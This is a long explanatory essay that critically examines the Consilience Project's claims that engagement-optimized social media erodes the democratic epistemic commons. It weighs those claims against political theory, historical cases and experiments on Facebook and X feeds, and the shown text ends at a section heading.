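# The epistemic commons: the Consilience Project's argument that engagement-driven technology and AI erode democracy

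## What is the epistemic commons, and why would democracy depend on it?

The epistemic commons consists of the public and private spaces, norms and institutions through which a society learns together and decides what to accept as true. It includes newspapers, schools, universities, town meetings and websites where people argue about politics, as well as habits like checking a story before passing it on. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, and a commons is a resource that everyone shares, such as clean air. Writers on democracy have long held that self-government needs something of this kind. The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021) is a recent, strongly worded version of this view. It argues that the American commons has broken down and that American democracy cannot function without a healthy one.

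The Consilience Project is a publication of the Civilization Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks to civilization as a whole. Its leads include Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher, and Zak Stein, who works on education and psychology. No article carries an individual byline. *About the Project* says that anonymity makes readers judge the content rather than the writer, lets writers speak without fear of reprisal, removes the temptation to chase popularity, and gives the whole team a stake in every piece. The institute takes responsibility for the content. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Epistemic Commons* dates the lead essay to February 27, 2021, and credits it to Schmachtenberger personally, but that credit is wrong by the project's own rule. Anonymity is a drawback for a group whose subject is trust in sources, because readers cannot find out what the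 writer of a given essay knows about, for example, Weimar Germany. The project still publishes occasionally, but no longer on a regular schedule.

### Where the idea comes from

The Consilience Project's glossary defines the epistemic commons as the spaces where people pursue "a mutual understanding of issues critical to their society", together with the norms, systems and institutions that support them. It gives the town hall and Twitter as examples of public spaces. The essay itself sets a higher standard, describing a healthy commons as a public sphere in which widely trusted institutions sort raw information until the public accepts certain facts as true. Every society has a commons in the glossary's sense, though its condition varies, but it is less clear whether any society has had one in the essay's sense.

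The project acknowledges two intellectual predecessors. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, argued that an opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true, and that wrong opinions get corrected only where people are free to attack them. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher, supplied the term "public sphere". Eley, in *Nations, Publics, and Political Cultures*, summarizes it as "a sphere which mediates between society and state", where people come together to form and voice opinions on matters that concern them all, and dates its growth to the later eighteenth century. Late in life, in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022), Habermas still called deliberation an "existential precondition" of any democracy worthy of the name in a society of many faiths and ways of life. The project similarly calls a healthy public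 sphere an "existential necessity".

The project, however, wants a public that can reach consensus on basic facts, while Habermas asks for consensus on constitutional principles and expects dissent about nearly everything else, because people need to be able to say "no" to each other to learn from each other.

A third ancestor of the argument is the American philosopher John Dewey, though the essay doesn't name him. Dewey treated democracy as a form of social inquiry, in which a public tries out answers to its problems and learns from the results. The project likewise compares democracy to the scientific method, because each achieves more than any one person could alone. Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) addressed the journalist Walter Lippmann's doubts that ordinary citizens could take part in such inquiry. Schudson (2008) points out that the two men never had the debate scholars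 often attribute to them, since Dewey was discussing Lippmann but it is not clear that Lippmann thought he was discussing anything with Dewey.

### The argument of the lead essay

With its steps pulled apart, the argument runs like this:

1. Good decisions depend on good sensemaking, meaning the work of interpreting information and experience as a basis for action. Nobody can take in all the information there is, so a decision-maker needs ways of telling what is relevant, what is accurate and which plans are likely to fail.
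2. The sensemaking that matters most is that of whoever holds power. An absolute monarchy such as Saudi Arabia can concentrate on the judgment of the monarch and the court, and a party-state such as China on that of the party leadership.
3. In a democracy the citizens hold power, so a democracy needs good sensemaking across the whole public. That takes a sound public sphere.
4. Where the public sphere is unsound, voters pick out the wrong problems, elect incompetent leaders and let failed policies go unpunished. Government stops working.
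5. Citizens who do not understand what they are agreeing to have not really consented to it. Government loses its legitimacy.
6. Power makes it easier to get more power. Checks and balances slow this down, but private interests can capture courts, regulators and elected offices when the majority pays no attention.
7. The American public sphere is "profoundly broken". American democracy is therefore failing.

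Schmachtenberger made the same contrast between rulers and citizens in a 2021 interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, whose host was an adviser to the project. He argued that under a king or a politburo, only the rulers have to understand the issues, but that participatory government makes no sense if the people cannot follow what their government is deciding.

Failed policy, hollow consent and concentrated power are separate harms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a competent civil service might deliver good policy to a public that understands none of it. The public's consent would be hollow, but policy might not fail, at least for a while.

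The Consilience Project supports its argument with historical examples. The American founders wrote free speech into the First Amendment and relied on a free press, public education, freedom of association and a postal system to keep citizens informed. The project argues that they could do this because they came from a culture of cafés, salons and letter-writing that already valued reason. By contrast, it says, democratic institutions were introduced without such a culture in the Weimar Republic in Germany, the Second Spanish Republic, and more recently Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq, where they either collapsed or became dysfunctional for a long time.

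Most of the causes the essay names for the American decline are older than the smartphone. Large news companies have grown partisan and benefited from the collapse of local papers. Universities have split into a few winners and many losers. Broadcast sound bites and interest-group advertising have changed how voters relate to their representatives. The project adds "narrative warfare", its term for using slanted stories and selected facts as weapons in a contest for power. The essay blames social media in only one sentence, alongside narrative warfare and institutional decline, for being "ubiquitous yet opaquely curated". Elsewhere it lists Facebook and Twitter among the places where people can still exchange opinions, so it would be wrong to cite the essay as an indictment of the platforms.

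The proposed remedy is a cultural movement that values good reasoning and open dialogue, whose members would rebuild old institutions or found new ones. The essay doesn't propose specific laws or offer an institution as a model. The Consilience Project's *Executive Summary* presents the project's own work as a catalyst for such a movement, through better media and political literacy. The proposal is somewhat circular, since a public that has lost the ability to reason together would need that ability to recover it.

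### Problems too large to understand

The companion essay, *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, argues instead that the problems themselves have outgrown the public's capacity to learn about them. It borrows the word "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton for things, such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear waste, that are so vast and entangled that even good science cannot fully explain or predict them. Its main example is the ocean. For millennia people more or less agreed on what the ocean was, because they could swim in it and fish from it. Scientists now describe it through networks of sensors and models of acidity, temperature and stored carbon, and their success has also shown them much more clearly what they do not know. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, nobody could say what the long-term damage would be.

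The project takes the idea of a "risk society" from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Such a society spends more and more of its effort on dangers its own industry created. Most of these dangers are invisible without experts, who disagree on details, so citizens depend on the media to tell them what is going on. The media tend to reduce the science to one official view. A camp of counter-experts then forms around whatever that view left out, and the two sides fight. All of this now happens on phones, through services whose owners built them to hold attention.

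The project argues that people respond by swinging between two attitudes. Epistemic nihilism is the feeling that nothing can really be known, so claims of truth are only moves in a struggle for power. Epistemic hubris is unwarranted certainty about complex questions that remain open. Both attitudes leave people with no reason to learn, because they think either that knowledge is impossible or that they already have it. The project recommends humility, which means believing that many things can be known while staying open to correction. Drawing again on Habermas, it proposes judging a society more by how well its schools, courts, markets and agencies can keep learning than by which beliefs are widespread.

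The project's call for humility is hard to dispute as advice to individuals, but it has a weakness when some people are trying to mislead the public. The project treats "the science is settled" as the typical refrain of hubris, with only a limited number of exceptions. *Citizen Knowledge* (Herzog, 2024) describes how the tobacco industry, from the middle of the last century, paid the few scientists willing to deny that smoking causes lung cancer and exploited reporters' habit of giving both sides, which delayed regulation for decades. The industry claimed that the question was still open, and a citizen who had learned only humility would have been especially easy to persuade. Citizens also need to be able to tell honest uncertainty from the manufactured kind, and they can hardly do so without institutions they have reason to trust.

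### How much do voters need to know?

The two essays are hard to reconcile. According to the first, citizens need accurate information about the world, and they best fulfill their duty by debating in public, maintaining direct relationships with their representatives and auditing the government. According to the second, the most important public problems are beyond lay understanding and difficult even for specialists. If both are right, no democracy can meet the first essay's standard. The project responds by asking citizens to be willing to learn rather than to achieve mastery, while others have concluded that the standard was wrong to begin with.

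Lippmann was one of them. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he argued that citizens are outsiders to almost every public question and can do little more than back one set of insiders against another. The philosopher Karl Popper later made a similarly modest case for elections, arguing that they let people get rid of a bad government without bloodshed. On this view, voters can leave vaccines and monetary policy to experts, so long as they notice when things go badly. Calhoun (2024) judged that the reasons to doubt the project of a democratic public sphere are about as prominent now as they were in 1925.

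Even so, the modest view needs more of a commons than it seems to. To throw out a bad government, voters have to know that things went badly and who was responsible. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller notes in *Is There Still a Liberal Public Sphere in the US?* (2024) that regional papers can no longer afford correspondents in Washington, which makes it harder for their readers to learn what their member of Congress is doing. Relying on experts does not solve the problem, because somebody has to keep the experts honest. Without that check, experts can mislead the public, as scientists funded by tobacco companies did about the dangers of smoking.

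A theorem from the eighteenth century helps to locate the disagreement. The Marquis de Condorcet imagined a vote between two options, one of them better, in which each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the better one. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority chooses correctly rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,001 voters and *p* at 0.51, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With *p* at 0.49, it is right about 2 percent of the time. The theorem lends some support to Popper's side, because it shows that a majority can be reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. But this requires *p* to be above one half and voters' errors to be independent. If everyone hears and believes the same falsehood, ten thousand votes contain little more information than one. A working commons could fairly be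 described as keeping voters at least slightly better than chance and preventing them from all making the same mistakes.

The theorem leaves out most of politics, so the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson prefers Dewey's model in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). In that model, different citizens know different things, they talk before they vote, and a government learns from elections and protests that a policy has failed. Anderson's case study is a set of community forestry groups in South Asia that suppressed women's participation, which weakened the groups' ability to learn about the forests they managed. General education could not have given the men in the meetings the knowledge the women had. The strongest reply to those who would leave government to the well informed is that some people who would fail a civics test have relevant information.

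Habermas describes a division of labor in which the public sphere makes an essential but limited contribution to democracy. Citizens form opinions there, journalists filter what reaches them, and parliaments and courts deliberate and make binding decisions. Such a democracy needs reliable sources and voters who can roughly tell which sources are reliable, but it doesn't need every voter to understand a technical subject like virology.

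Some theorists reject epistemic defenses of democracy altogether. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, includes among them followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who want to keep truth and politics apart, and egalitarians who value democracy for its fair procedures. On their view, a democracy that decides badly is still a democracy. This is an objection to the project's claim that a misinformed democracy "has essentially failed". It is a weaker objection to the need for a commons, since Arendt, as Müller reads her, wanted a plurality of opinions constrained by facts.

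### Was the commons ever healthy?

The project writes of restoring and rebooting, which implies that conditions were once better, but the history of the early American press offers little support for that. Müller recounts that Thomas Jefferson, whose faith in the people the project quotes with approval, paid a journalist to spread falsehoods about George Washington and Alexander Hamilton. The Sedition Act of 1798 effectively made it a crime to criticize the sitting president. By some estimates, up to 80 percent of American newspapers in the mid-nineteenth century had links to a political party. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, Habermas describes customers of English coffee houses discussing papers that included Defoe's *Review* and Swift's *Examiner*, both of which were also partisan.

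The founders' republic excluded enslaved people and women from political life. Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, made exclusion central to the criticism of Habermas, and Jane Mansbridge, in *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"*, credits Fraser with replacing the single public sphere with many competing publics. If that account is more accurate, some of what looks like fragmentation today may be people joining a debate that used to exclude them.

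The other candidate for a golden age is the middle of the twentieth century, and the project laments that media and schools have since lost their "monopoly on consensus reality". But a monopoly can produce consensus without producing much truth. Müller points out that older white men largely decided what counted as news in those years. Reporters who thought Senator Joseph McCarthy was a demagogue still felt that neutrality required them to print what he said.

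The best reply is that there was no golden age, but a deeply flawed commons can still get worse. Müller also stresses how dense American communications were by the end of the eighteenth century. Congress subsidized newspapers through low postal rates, and newspapers made up as much as 70 percent of the mail in the 1790s and 95 percent in the 1830s. Partisan papers could serve as "epistemic trustees", supplying information and helping readers make sense of it in light of shared commitments, though they did this badly when they lied. But the opening claim that democracy "cannot function" without a healthy public sphere is still too strong, because American democracy, such as it was, functioned for generations with a scurrilous one.

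### Weimar, Spain and Iraq

The project cites failed democracies as evidence for that claim, but each of them had other troubles. Weimar Germany went through defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment. In Spain, generals rose against the Republic with German and Italian help. Foreign armies overthrew the previous governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, and insurgencies followed. The project itself notes that such democracies often began in war or subjugation, which could also explain why they failed. Weimar is also an awkward example because Germany then had high literacy, a vast press and some of the world's best universities. Its newspapers were fiercely partisan, but so were those of nineteenth-century America.

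The list also omits the cases that turned out well. India became a democracy when fewer than one in five of its people could read. West Germany became one under Allied occupation, and Habermas thinks its population then needed half a century to acquire a liberal political culture. Its democratic institutions therefore preceded the culture that the project says must come first.

Habermas thinks culture matters to democracy, but so do a fair degree of social equality and a welfare state that can restrain the economy's tendency to divide people. In his account, the crowd that stormed the Capitol in January 2021 responded to Donald Trump partly because political elites had disappointed many citizens' legitimate expectations for decades. If he is right, bad government first damaged the epistemic commons, and that damage then led to more bad government.

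A defender of the project would have a stronger case with smaller comparisons, such as those between American towns. Müller reports that one in five American local newspapers has disappeared since 2004, and researchers have associated closures with lower turnout, fewer candidates and more victories for incumbents. These too are correlations, and a town that loses its paper may be losing its employers at the same time. But the towns share a constitution and a national economy, which Weimar and Iraq do not. Researchers can also check the proposed mechanism, which is that officials have less reason to fear voters when no reporter attends council meetings.

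## How are platforms that compete for attention supposed to damage it?

Much of the advertising money that once paid for local reporters now goes to technology companies such as Google and Meta. The lead essay barely mentions these companies, but the Consilience Project's four-part series on propaganda, published in 2021, gives them a central role. The third part, *The End of Propaganda*, explains the mechanism most clearly.

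A free service such as Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it earns more the longer they stay. Its software predicts what each person will click, share or linger over and puts that first, a practice called engagement optimization. The project argues that this favors posts that are catchy, emotionally intense and in agreement with what the user already believes. Propaganda tends to have the same qualities, so the software spreads it even if nobody at the company wants that.

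People then adapt to what spreads. Users learn from likes and view counts which remarks earn approval. Political campaigns hire trolls and run automated accounts. A video shot on a phone can do better than a television special that cost millions, so amateurs compete with governments and news companies. Readers who find rival "facts" in the comments under every article stop taking officials at their word, and unofficial propaganda gains influence in their place.

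The project acknowledges that newspapers have sold fear for centuries, and it explains what is new by comparing phones with television. A television set stayed in the living room, showed everyone the same program and could not observe the viewer. A phone goes everywhere with its owner, records what they look at, shows each person something different and lets users put pressure on each other. Marco Fioretti, a technology writer who doubted some of the project's conclusions, stressed this last difference in Zona-M's *The 60-years old link between prison camps and social media*.

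Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, anger might keep people scrolling for a minute but drive them away over a month, or people might see more angry posts without becoming angrier themselves. The business model makes the explanation plausible, but only experiments on real feeds can show how large the effects are.

### The arms race

The series opens with the Consilience Project's *It's a MAD Information War*. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that any country that used its nuclear weapons would be destroyed in return. The project argues that propaganda leads to a similar outcome, "the total collapse of the epistemic commons", in which language no longer helps anyone cooperate. Its examples include Blacktivist, a popular Twitter account that Russian trolls ran while posing as a Black American activist, and the bots that it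 says both American parties used in 2016 and 2020. Much of this material was true, so fact-checking would not have stopped it.

The project thinks manipulation brings only short-term gains, partly because manipulators end up fooling themselves. It says that during the Cold War, both the CIA and the KGB deceived their own governments about how well their campaigns were going. Leaders who employ professional deceivers cannot trust the reports they get from them, and decisions get worse until the system collapses, as the Soviet Union did. But the Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, which is too long to call short-term.

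An example that is not in the essay shows why groups might keep manipulating the public even though they all lose by it. Suppose ten groups share a public sphere. A group that manipulates gains 3 points, perhaps in votes or donations. It also takes 1 point from every group, including itself, because everyone can trust a little less of what they hear. Manipulating therefore leaves a group 2 points better off than refraining, whatever the others do. If all ten manipulate, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. Each would have 0 if none did, but a group that stops alone drops to −9, because the other nine still manipulate.

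With ten groups, the trap exists only if a group's gain from manipulating is more than one and less than ten times the cost to each group. If the cost were 0.2 instead of 1, all ten could manipulate and each would still finish at +1. The project gives figures for how far propaganda travels, but doesn't estimate how much damage it does relative to what the propagandist gains.

The example also shows a weakness in the nuclear analogy. When nuclear deterrence works, it does so because retaliation would be quick and obvious. Here the damage is slow, spread thinly and hard to trace, so nobody has a reason to hold back alone. The Consilience Project wants the parties to agree to put these weapons aside, but an agreement would need a definition of propaganda that an inspector could apply. In the second essay of the series, the project calls propaganda the "evil twin" of education and says the two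 can use the same technology and even the same content. They differ in whether the sender wants to close the gap in knowledge or keep it open, and that intention is much harder to verify than a count of missiles.

Damage to the epistemic commons resembles air pollution more than overgrazing, the textbook case in which herders ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many animals. A million people can read an accurate report without using it up, so the harm comes from what people add, as with smoke in the air. Protecting a pasture requires limits on who may use it, but reducing pollution requires limits on what people release, and such limits carry their own dangers when the pollutant is speech. Attention is an exception because it can be used up. An hour spent on a rumor is not available for anything else, and platforms compete for attention roughly as herders compete for grass.

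### Official campaigns and useful arguments

*The End of Propaganda* applies the same reasoning to governments. The project argues that their campaigns used to unite the public and now divide it. Its main historical example is the Committee on Public Information, which the American government created during the First World War under George Creel, a newspaperman. The committee recruited teachers, preachers and advertising agencies and supplied reporters with so much official material that Creel needed little censorship. The campaign for the polio vaccine later used similar methods. According to the project, these campaigns succeeded because most people who doubted the official figures had no other sources to consult. Today a public health campaign provokes a counter-campaign, and the two together create more confusion than agreement. A government that insists on controlling the message may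 end up shutting off large parts of the Internet, as Zambia did during an election. The project wants governments to open their data to the public and teach people to use it instead.

This probably makes the old campaigns look more persuasive than they were. Creel wrote a book about the committee's work called *How We Advertised America*. Edward Bernays, whom the project quotes at length on the power of propaganda, sold public relations for a living. Both had reasons to exaggerate how well propaganda worked. The project also reports that vigilantes tarred and feathered people during the war and hanged at least one man, so some of the unity may have come from fear. The COVID campaigns divided Americans, but most American adults still took a vaccine.

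*Where Arguments Come From*, a separate Consilience Project essay, describes a cause of damage that doesn't depend on algorithms. Interest groups look for intellectuals whose arguments suit them, then reward those people with money, jobs and an audience. Few of the intellectuals sell out on purpose. Most drift toward positions that a group they already like will reward. As a result, the arguments the public hears most are those that serve an interest group, whether or not they are true. An argument without organized backers, such as the case for shorter copyright terms, tends to fade.

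In 1974, for example, the economist Arthur Laffer sketched a curve at a dinner with Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney and a columnist to show that higher tax rates can bring in less revenue. The columnist popularized it, and Ronald Reagan's administration later used the idea to justify tax cuts. Drug companies funded sympathetic research on statins, which lower cholesterol, and in 2004 journalists revealed that the people who wrote the national recommendations had taken undisclosed payments. The motive can also be altruistic. In 1983 scientists who feared nuclear war publicized "nuclear winter" in a newspaper supplement and on television before publishing it in *Science*, and presented a plausible hypothesis as proven.

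None of this required a ranked feed, so changing the feeds would not end it. However, the project mostly chose ideas that became famous, so its examples are not evidence of how often a wealthy backer is decisive. It admits that many campaigns fail. For instance, the share of Americans who are vegetarian had not changed in two decades, despite years of advocacy.

### Do platforms coerce minds?

That admission is hard to reconcile with the final essay in the propaganda series, the Consilience Project's *Social Media Enables Undue Influence*. Undue influence is a legal term for pressure that overrides a person's free choice. The project says it means the term literally, writing that, under certain conditions, "these technologies do exert undue influence". If that is right, as the project acknowledges, it is unclear whether people who break the law at a protest are responsible for their actions,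 or what an election means.

Its criteria come from research on prisoners. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed people who had been through Chinese "thought reform" and identified eight signs of it:

- control of a person's surroundings and communication
- staged mystical experiences
- impossible standards of purity
- compulsory confession
- doctrine treated as sacred science
- loaded language
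- doctrine placed above personal experience
- the belief that outsiders have no right to exist

The psychologist Margaret Singer worked with American soldiers who had been prisoners in the Korean War, and she later studied cults. Her six conditions are control of a person's time and surroundings, a sense of powerlessness and dependence, rewards and punishments that suppress old behavior, rewards and punishments that produce the behavior leaders want, a closed logic in which doubters blame themselves, and concealment of the whole plan.

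Some of this resembles social media. Lifton described "thought-terminating clichés", slogans that end an argument, and people get likes for repeating them. Few users know how a platform decides what to show them. But Lifton's prisoners were hungry and short of sleep, and they could not leave. Singer also assumes leaders with an agenda, while the project says the hallmarks appear online "usually without any centralized authority or plan". The project could reply that each advertiser or campaign has its own agenda, but rival manipulators who contradict each other do not control anyone's surroundings as a prison camp does. The project itself argues in *The End of Propaganda* that official campaigns fail because "the epistemic backdoor is always open", which makes it hard to see how the same users could be cut off from other views.

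The historical evidence is weak too. The project begins with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which it says caused a panic across New Jersey. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, two media scholars, wrote in Slate (2013) that the panic was almost too small to measure. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2 percent said they were listening to the play. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, estimated that about a million people were frightened, but he relied on a survey taken six weeks later, after sensational press coverage. W. Joseph Campbell pointed out in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* that even Cantril's figures imply most listeners were not upset. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) puts the number who fled outdoors at fewer than 50, on a generous reading.

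The legend would have been a good example for *Where Arguments Come From*. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio and wanted radio to look dangerous, and CBS later celebrated the broadcast, which made the network's hold over audiences look impressive. The project's second example, a version broadcast in Ecuador, did end in a deadly riot, though it happened in 1949, not a year after Welles's broadcast as the project claims. But the crowd rioted after learning the story was false, which suggests anger at a hoax more than mind control.

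Psychologists also dispute the theory behind the criteria. In the 1980s Singer led a task force on cults for the American Psychological Association (APA). The APA (1987) rejected the task force's report, saying it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary" for approval. In a 1989 memo the APA added that reviewers had found the supporting studies methodologically weak. The APA board said it lacked the information to take a position on the theory. Still, a federal judge excluded Singer's testimony in 1990, so it is odd for the project to rely on "technical legal definitions provided by psychologists".

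Research on foreign propaganda gives another reason for doubt. *From Panic to Policy* (Wilde, 2024) found no consensus among researchers that it works. One study it describes, by Eady and colleagues, found no significant link between exposure to Russian posts before the 2016 election and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The question isn't settled, because earlier research had suggested that Russian activity did move public opinion, and a study of one campaign cannot detect a slow loss of trust over decades. But the project's figure, that Americans shared Russian propaganda hundreds of millions of times, measures only how far it spread. Even if propaganda persuades few people, the arms race would continue, because campaigns will pay for manipulation as long as they believe it works.

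The project would have a stronger argument if it claimed only that platforms manipulate people by exploiting their habits and hiding how they do it. That claim could justify regulation without implying that voters have lost their free will.

### Warnings that add to the distrust

The project acknowledges that its own series could help propagandists who want people to distrust everything, because it could persuade readers that propaganda is everywhere. It even raises the possibility that its own text is propaganda. Such distrust existed before social media. In the late 1930s, after Americans had learned how their government misled them in the First World War, "It's all propaganda, anyway" became a common saying.

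Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, measured this side effect in an experiment with 1,790 Americans. One group read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read a balanced article that added evidence of disinformation's limited reach, and a control group read nothing. On seven-point scales, the alarmist article raised the perceived threat by 0.17, lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 and raised support for restricting online speech by 0.19. The last two effects were barely statistically significant. The article had no detectable effect on people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat by 0.81 and had no detectable effect on the other measures. The control group already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7,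 so the alarmist article had little room to raise it.

Other results are mixed. In *Too Much Alarmism*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues report preliminary findings from 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. Alarmist messages increased polarization compared with calmer ones, but did not significantly change satisfaction with democracy. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, an experiment with 1,105 Americans, found that warnings did not affect people's overall ability to tell true from false, though under some conditions they made people rate accurate information as less true. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, based on an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium, found no general loss of trust in accurate news. Messages that discussed both fake and reliable news made readers more critical of false articles and more confident in accurate ones.

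The side effects of a single warning therefore seem small and depend on how it is written. These experiments did not test the project's essays, but a series that describes its readers as "in a war zone" and warns of "information weapons of mass destruction" is closer to the alarmist article than to the balanced one.

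## What do experiments on social media feeds show?

The Consilience Project's case against the platforms makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence: ranking by engagement changes what people see, what they see changes their attitudes or beliefs, and these changes together damage democracy. Researchers have good evidence on the first claim and mixed evidence on the second, but hardly anyone has found a way to test the third.

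### What ranking adds to a feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

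The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings normally vary, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17.

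The ratings give only limited support to the defense that a platform gives people what they want. Participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. The accounts people chose to follow can't explain the extra anger, since the chronological tweets came from those accounts too. Participants reported their feelings tweet by tweet, right after reading, so the audit can't show whether the bad feeling lasted.

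### Null results from Facebook

Researchers working with Meta looked for lasting effects of changes to social media feeds during the 2020 American election. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. In other trials on Facebook, they removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. The changes affected what people saw, and people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. But the researchers detected no meaningful change in political attitudes or polarization, as the philosopher Dan Williams recounts in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*.

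The results came out in 2023, and critics soon disputed what they meant. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* objected that Meta and some headlines were promoting them as causal evidence in the company's favor. The political scientist Kevin Munger noted that the experiments were already 32 months old and that TikTok had since upended social media. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the "normal" feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. This mainly undermines the finding that Facebook's ranking showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did.

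The measured effect of Facebook's algorithm on echo chambers depends on whether one counts all content or only political content. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, report that the algorithm showed people more content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Solomon Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that it showed them less political content from those sources. Both can be true if the algorithm favored like-minded friends and pages but showed less political content overall.

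### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed the algorithm from the feeds of people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of introducing one. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers therefore didn't need X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

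Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 the chronological one. The experiment switched about half of the chronological users to the algorithmic feed and about half of the algorithmic users to the chronological feed. The rest kept their existing feed as a comparison. About 85 percent said they had mostly or always kept to the assigned feed.

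The effects, in standard deviations, were lopsided:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

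\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off didn't produce the opposite effects, though the group that did so was large enough that effects of the same size should have shown up.

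Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had later switched back. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off after years of using it kept following the accounts they had added. If this explanation is right, the Meta researchers could have found no effect even though Facebook's algorithm had once had one.

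Another possible explanation is that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these traits did not change the result, but unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter. The shift in opinion also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

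The experiment shows that a private company's default setting can change opinions on a war and a criminal case within two months. That is relevant to the concern about concentrated power in the lead essay, whichever direction opinions move. It isn't obvious that these changes damage the epistemic commons. Moving people to the right on immigration or Ukraine does not make them less able to reason, and readers will disagree about whether it makes them more mistaken. The experiment also does not separate the effect of engagement optimization from the effects of whatever else X's engineers or its owner, Elon Musk, wanted from the feed.

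A less publicized finding, closer to the project's concerns, is that news organizations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 percent in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27 percent versus 22) and of entertainment (52 percent versus 42). The researchers did not test whether users ended up knowing less.

### Hostile posts, turned up and down

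X's own algorithm did not change affective polarization, but a more targeted reordering of the feed did. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, again without the company's permission. (Platforms rarely cooperate with such experiments, as Joshua Tucker, who had co-led the Meta research, and Jenny Allen explain in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).) A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

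*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the 1,256 participants first used X normally for three days in the summer of 2024. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which saw 91 percent fewer than its controls. Another group saw 23 percent more than its controls. Afterward, people who saw less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed by 4 or 5 points while people were scrolling, but the researchers detected no emotional effect after the experiment ended.

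The change in warmth equals roughly three years of the long-run rise in American partisan dislike, but it is only about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the group that saw less hostility runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment, so the effect might have faded within a week. That could partly explain why Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on this measure after seven weeks. Another possible reason is that X's ordinary ranking changes the amount of hostility much less than the extension did.

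One exploratory result fits poorly with the project's account of why hostility spreads. Hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts of all kinds got more than other posts. An engagement-based ranking might therefore spread hostility just by favoring politics, even if users have no particular preference for outrage.

### Is the algorithm a scapegoat?

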